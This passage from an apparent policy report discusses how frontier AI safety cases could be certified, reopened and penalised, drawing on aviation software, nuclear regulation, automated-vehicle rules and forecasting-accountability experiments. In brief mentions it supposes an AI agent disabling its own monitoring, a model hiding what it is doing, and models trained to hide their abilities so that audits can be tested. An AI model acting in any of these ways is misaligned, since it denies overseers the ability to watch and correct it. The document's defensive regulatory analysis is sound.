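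Anthropic then had a model check every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but 757 came from the company's own teams and most of the others from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, which left 62 conversations. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also revised its February risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons upward, though no higher than "low".

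This was a good reason to reopen the case, even without evidence that anyone had been harmed, because an argument that relies on safeguards fails for any group of users the safeguards don't cover. News from outside can also defeat a claim. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. In the worked fragment, a report like that should make the experts reconsider how many groups would try.

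A rival or campaigner could keep a safe model off the market indefinitely if any doubt were enough to reopen a case, but the certifier would act too late if reopening it required proof of harm. Developers and certifiers can avoid some of both problems by agreeing in advance on triggers for reopening a case and linking each to the claim it would defeat. Buhl and colleagues suggest regular updates as well as triggers such as a new jailbreak. In the fragment, the trigger could be any credible test in which more than 15 per cent of volunteers succeed with the model.

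A developer shouldn't be able to escape a trigger by rewriting it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons to whether a model can replace scarce human experts, which leaves out other ways a model might help someone develop them. He accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to relax a threshold, but wants them to need much stronger reasons when a model is about to cross it. For a certified model, the certifier should decide whether the developer can make the change.

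### Should an honest mistake protect the developer?

Courts usually don't punish a party that searched carefully and admitted its mistakes. The best argument for treating developers the same way is that it encourages them to report problems. Anthropic found and publicly reported the gap in its filters, and fining it heavily might discourage other companies from looking for similar problems. A developer that tests thoroughly will also find more of its mistakes than one that barely tests.

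The argument against protecting developers from penalties for honest mistakes is that the public is still harmed by them. A developer that knows it won't be penalized for an honest mistake has less reason to search for errors it hasn't thought of. Honesty is also hard to judge from outside, and a company could hire people to write a sincere, well-documented case without giving them enough time or access to find problems.

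A developer's honesty should affect its punishment but not whether its system stays certified. Once a serious objection to the safety case turns out to be true, the certificate should lapse or cover only the uses that are still safe, whoever was at fault. A regulator can then reduce or waive the fine for a developer that took reasonable care, reported the problem quickly and helped to fix it. A certificate shouldn't remove victims' right to compensation, because a careful mistake can injure people as badly as a careless one.

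Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could also use a written case after an accident to decide whether the developer was negligent. The case records what the developer believed before anyone knew the outcome, which should make hindsight bias a little easier to resist. But lawyers may then write the case, and replace a clear statement such as "we did not test the model with photographs" with something too vague to use against the company. A regulator could discourage this by refusing any protection for a weakness the developer knew about and left out.

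## Can the two standards be combined?

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and automated vehicles already combine the two standards. They set a safety goal, inspect the work meant to achieve it, and watch for trouble once the system is in use. They can usually correct a mistake before the same fault causes many more accidents. Regulators of frontier AI could copy much of this, but they might not get a chance to correct a mistake.

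### Aircraft software

An aircraft maker starts by asking what would happen if each system failed. Sassofia (2023), an aviation training company, defines a failure as catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. According to *AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopedia article on the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, each catastrophic failure must have an average chance below one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may be able to cause one.

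Regulators derived that figure from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once every million flight hours, and faulty aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or about one every ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

Engineers can calculate such figures for hardware. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This doesn't work for software, which fails because of bugs rather than wear. A bug is present in every copy from the start, so a second copy gives no protection, and nobody can run the software long enough to measure such a low failure rate. The industry's software standard, DO-178C, therefore sets no failure rate and instead requires more careful development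 where a failure could do more damage.

| Effect of a failure | Highest average chance per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | May be fairly common | D | 26 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 |

One objective is to trace the code back to written requirements. Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. Suppose an alarm should sound when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. Testers must show that it stops if only the wheels come down, and if only the aircraft climbs.

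None of this proves that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. The FAA's newer draft guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2022), describes its methods as a supplement to engineering judgement. The best evidence for the approach is that airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year on such software, and investigators have rarely blamed a crash on a coding error.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashed twice because of a mistake in the first step. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. That classification allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. Boeing later let the software move the tail about four times as far, but kept the classification.

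In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and 346 people died. The software worked as specified, so more careful coding wouldn't have saved them. Boeing had misjudged how pilots would react, and that judgement determined how much protection the rest of the process required.

Monitoring didn't prevent the second crash either. After the first, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first, and regulators grounded the fleet only after that.

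A regulator of frontier AI could adopt the principle that a more dangerous system needs more careful work, but not most of the DO-178C checklist, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that no engineer wrote requirements for.

### Nuclear safety goals

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death. If that risk is 5 in 10,000 a year, the plant may add 5 in 10 million. The NRC can't count deaths that rare, so it also uses the benchmark that serious damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, a frequency that engineers can estimate from the plant's equipment.

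To earn a licence, a nuclear plant has to meet detailed rules on design, maintenance and staff training, however low its calculated risk. NRC inspectors also work at the site full time.

When an inspector finds a lapse, analysts use the numbers to estimate how much it raised the yearly chance of core damage. The NRC rates an increase below one in a million green and gives the plant little extra attention. It rates an increase above one in 10,000 red and supervises the plant much more heavily. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. The NRC rated the lapse red, even though nobody was hurt.

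A similar method could help a regulator decide how seriously to take an AI developer's lapse. When Anthropic disclosed that some of its biological weapons filters hadn't been running, a regulator using this method would have estimated how much the gap raised the chance of an attack, even if it had found no victims. The estimate would be much less reliable than the NRC's, because nuclear analysts have failure records for pumps and valves.

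Even the nuclear risk estimates may be too low. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have had severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the American benchmark, though most of those reactors ran under other countries' rules. A single tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, and a risk model can easily leave out a shared cause like that.

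### Approving automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation on automated driving (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* identifies two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Canada, for example, must still write the rules into its own law.

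A manufacturer has four main things to do:

1. It sets up a safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, from design to retirement. UN News (2026) reports that auditors must check this system.
2. It writes a safety case arguing that the vehicle can handle the whole driving task.
3. It tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The simulator has to meet its own standards of credibility, since a car could pass thousands of virtual tests in a world with unrealistic pedestrians.
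4. It monitors the vehicles in service and reports problems, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes.

The draft regulation requires vehicles to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Gardner calls this approach performance-based, while Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as "safety assurance" without explicit performance metrics. Sidley's description is more useful because the draft sets a performance goal but doesn't define it by a crash rate. The drafts also rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to a session report quoted by GlobalAutoRegs.

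Bennett Jones adds that a vehicle can't use a system that modifies itself by learning in real time. This helps ensure that the car on the road still matches the one that passed the tests. Frontier models would need an equivalent rule about updates, because developers change them often.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts a similar combination into law. Ministers must write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and hiding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. The government must monitor the vehicles in use and can fine the company or suspend its authorisation. A breach of traffic law can be enough for either penalty, even without a crash. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system running in the second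 half of 2027.

### What crash rates can and can't measure

The newest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. They judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the about 200 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

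The benefit varies with the city and with which crashes researchers count. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but a 4 per cent increase in Austin, where the cars had driven little. Waymo's figures to June 2026 show that crashes with a reported injury fell by 90 per cent in San Francisco and 84 per cent in Austin relative to human drivers.

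These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than ordinary drivers on the roads they use. They don't directly show that the cars meet the UN or British standard, because ordinary drivers include drunk and tired ones, who are not careful and competent. Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo published how far its cars had driven without a human driver.

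Crash rates can also leave out dangerous behaviour. By 1 December 2025, Waymo had received 20 citations in Austin since the start of the school year over how its cars behaved around stopped school buses, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The company said it had updated the software by 17 November, but on 12 January another Waymo car passed a bus with its stop arms out, after a remote assistant had answered "No" to a prompt from the car. The NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, found that five other vehicles passed the same bus and that nobody crashed. A regulator looking only at crashes would have missed the problem, and it would have been wrong to accept the November update as a complete fix.

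Waymo recalled cars in May 2026 because of another fault. On faster roads, a car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that Waymo restricted driving in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix. Monitoring worked reasonably well here because the company could change every car's software and operating limits remotely.

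### Judging people by process, outcome or both

Psychologists have tested how people perform when held accountable for their methods or for their results. Many earlier studies found that people did better when accountable for their methods, but most of these studies lasted a single session and used tasks whose answers the researchers already knew. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer experiment. Its 1,850 volunteers forecast world events between August 2014 and June 2015, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could answer up to 137 questions and update their forecasts as often as they liked.

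All the volunteers took the same 90-minute course in forecasting. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be judged on process, on accuracy or equally on both. Half of the process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other half, trained forecasters outside the experiment rated the volunteers' written reasoning.

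The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. They also recorded how often the outside raters changed their own forecasts after reading a volunteer's reasoning.

| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that changed a rater's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
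| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The differences in accuracy are modest. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who always assigned a 63 per cent chance to the right answer would score about 0.277, and one who always assigned it 59 per cent would score about 0.330. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the year. Among individual forecasters, those judged on both process and outcomes did about as well as those judged only on outcomes.

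A group that answered to nobody scored 0.411. That comparison is weaker, because its members joined by a different route and had no training.

People judged on process explained themselves more persuasively, which is useful to a certifier that has to understand a developer's reasoning. But their reasoning wasn't better, since raters who changed their forecasts gained about the same accuracy whichever group had persuaded them.

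The experiment was unusually well suited to outcome accountability because forecasters learned the result of about three questions a month and could find out which of their methods worked. A developer trying to prevent a catastrophe gets no such feedback. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group. The volunteers were also individuals with no product to sell, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a company would behave under the same rules.

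Other work by the same research group is less encouraging about accountability. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Philip Tetlock, found that holding people accountable generally didn't improve their performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) distinguish two mistakes people make when conditions change: following the rules too closely and straying too far from them. Judging people on both process and outcome might limit both mistakes, but the forecasting experiment shows only that judging them on both can work when results arrive quickly.

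### Process before release, outcomes afterwards

The most obvious way to combine the two standards for frontier AI is to copy aviation. A developer would have to pass an inspection of its methods and safety case before release, and would lose its certificate if the model caused serious trouble in use. The certifier could specify in advance which events would lead to revocation, such as an AI agent disabling its own monitoring during real work.

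The strongest objection is that monitoring after release comes too late for irreversible harm. Regulators could ground the rest of the 737 MAX fleet after the second crash, but they couldn't recall an AI model whose weights someone had stolen, or undo an attack that killed thousands of people. The initial inspection would have to prevent those harms on its own, so adding a trigger for withdrawal wouldn't justify making the inspection less strict.

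Near misses can give some warning. Suppose 99 of every 100 serious incidents are near misses and one is a catastrophe, in random order. A regulator that withdraws the model after five near misses has a 95 per cent chance of acting before the catastrophe. If it hears about only one near miss in ten, that chance falls to 62 per cent. Some catastrophes may come without any near misses, particularly if an attacker prepares in secret or a model hides what it is doing.

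The certifier also has to act when it receives a warning. The FAA had an alarming risk estimate after the first MAX crash and still let the aircraft fly. Automatic suspension would avoid that delay, but it would sometimes withdraw a safe model. Waymo's school bus problem suggests that someone other than the developer should confirm a repair before the certifier restores the certificate.

### Outcome targets only where rates exist

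A regulator could set numerical limits for harms it can count, such as AI agents deleting customers' files, and rely on process for the rest. The regulator would need to know how often people used the model as well as how often it failed. Forty deletions would be alarming in 10,000 tasks but perhaps tolerable in a billion. Developers would therefore have to report usage. Most automated vehicle companies don't report the equivalent figure, which is mileage.

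This design is flawed because it applies the clearer standard to the smaller harms. A regulator could fine a developer for exceeding a limit on deleted files while setting no limit on the chance of a mass-casualty attack. The developer's managers might then move staff from preventing such attacks, a risk nobody can count, to preventing file deletions, which appear in the monthly figures.

Aviation offers a partial answer. Regulators set a target rate for catastrophic failures that is too low to measure directly, but the target still changes designs, because an engineer who can't get below one in a billion with one sensor has to add another. A limit on catastrophic AI risk could likewise make a developer add an independent safeguard, even if the certifier treated the final figure as a judgement. But engineers can measure how often a sensor fails, while AI developers often can't measure how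 often a safeguard fails against a determined attacker, so two developers could make different guesses and each reach the total they needed.

### Credit only for methods that outsiders have tested

Under a third design, a developer would get credit for a safety procedure only after outsiders had shown that it works. For example, before an audit for hidden dangerous behaviour could count, an independent team would plant such behaviour in test models and measure how often the audit found it. British researchers did something similar when they trained models to hide their abilities.

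This would make it harder to pass with paperwork alone, but the tests would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the audit found 18 of 20 planted problems, the 95 per cent interval for its true detection rate would run from 68 to 99 per cent. More seriously, planted problems may be easier to find than real ones. Outsiders can plant only the kinds of danger they have thought of, so an audit that finds all of those could still miss a new kind.

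In the forecasting experiment, Chang and colleagues built half of their process score from habits that had correlated with accuracy for three years, but people judged on process still made worse forecasts than those judged on results. A procedure that is a good sign of careful work when people choose it freely can be a poorer sign when they earn points for it. Certifiers would therefore have to keep retesting approved procedures, preferably with problems the developer hasn't seen.

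Waiting for outside validation could also discourage developers from using a promising new safeguard, since they would pay for it long before it counted toward certification. A certifier could let developers add untested safeguards at any time, as long as the safety case didn't depend on them.
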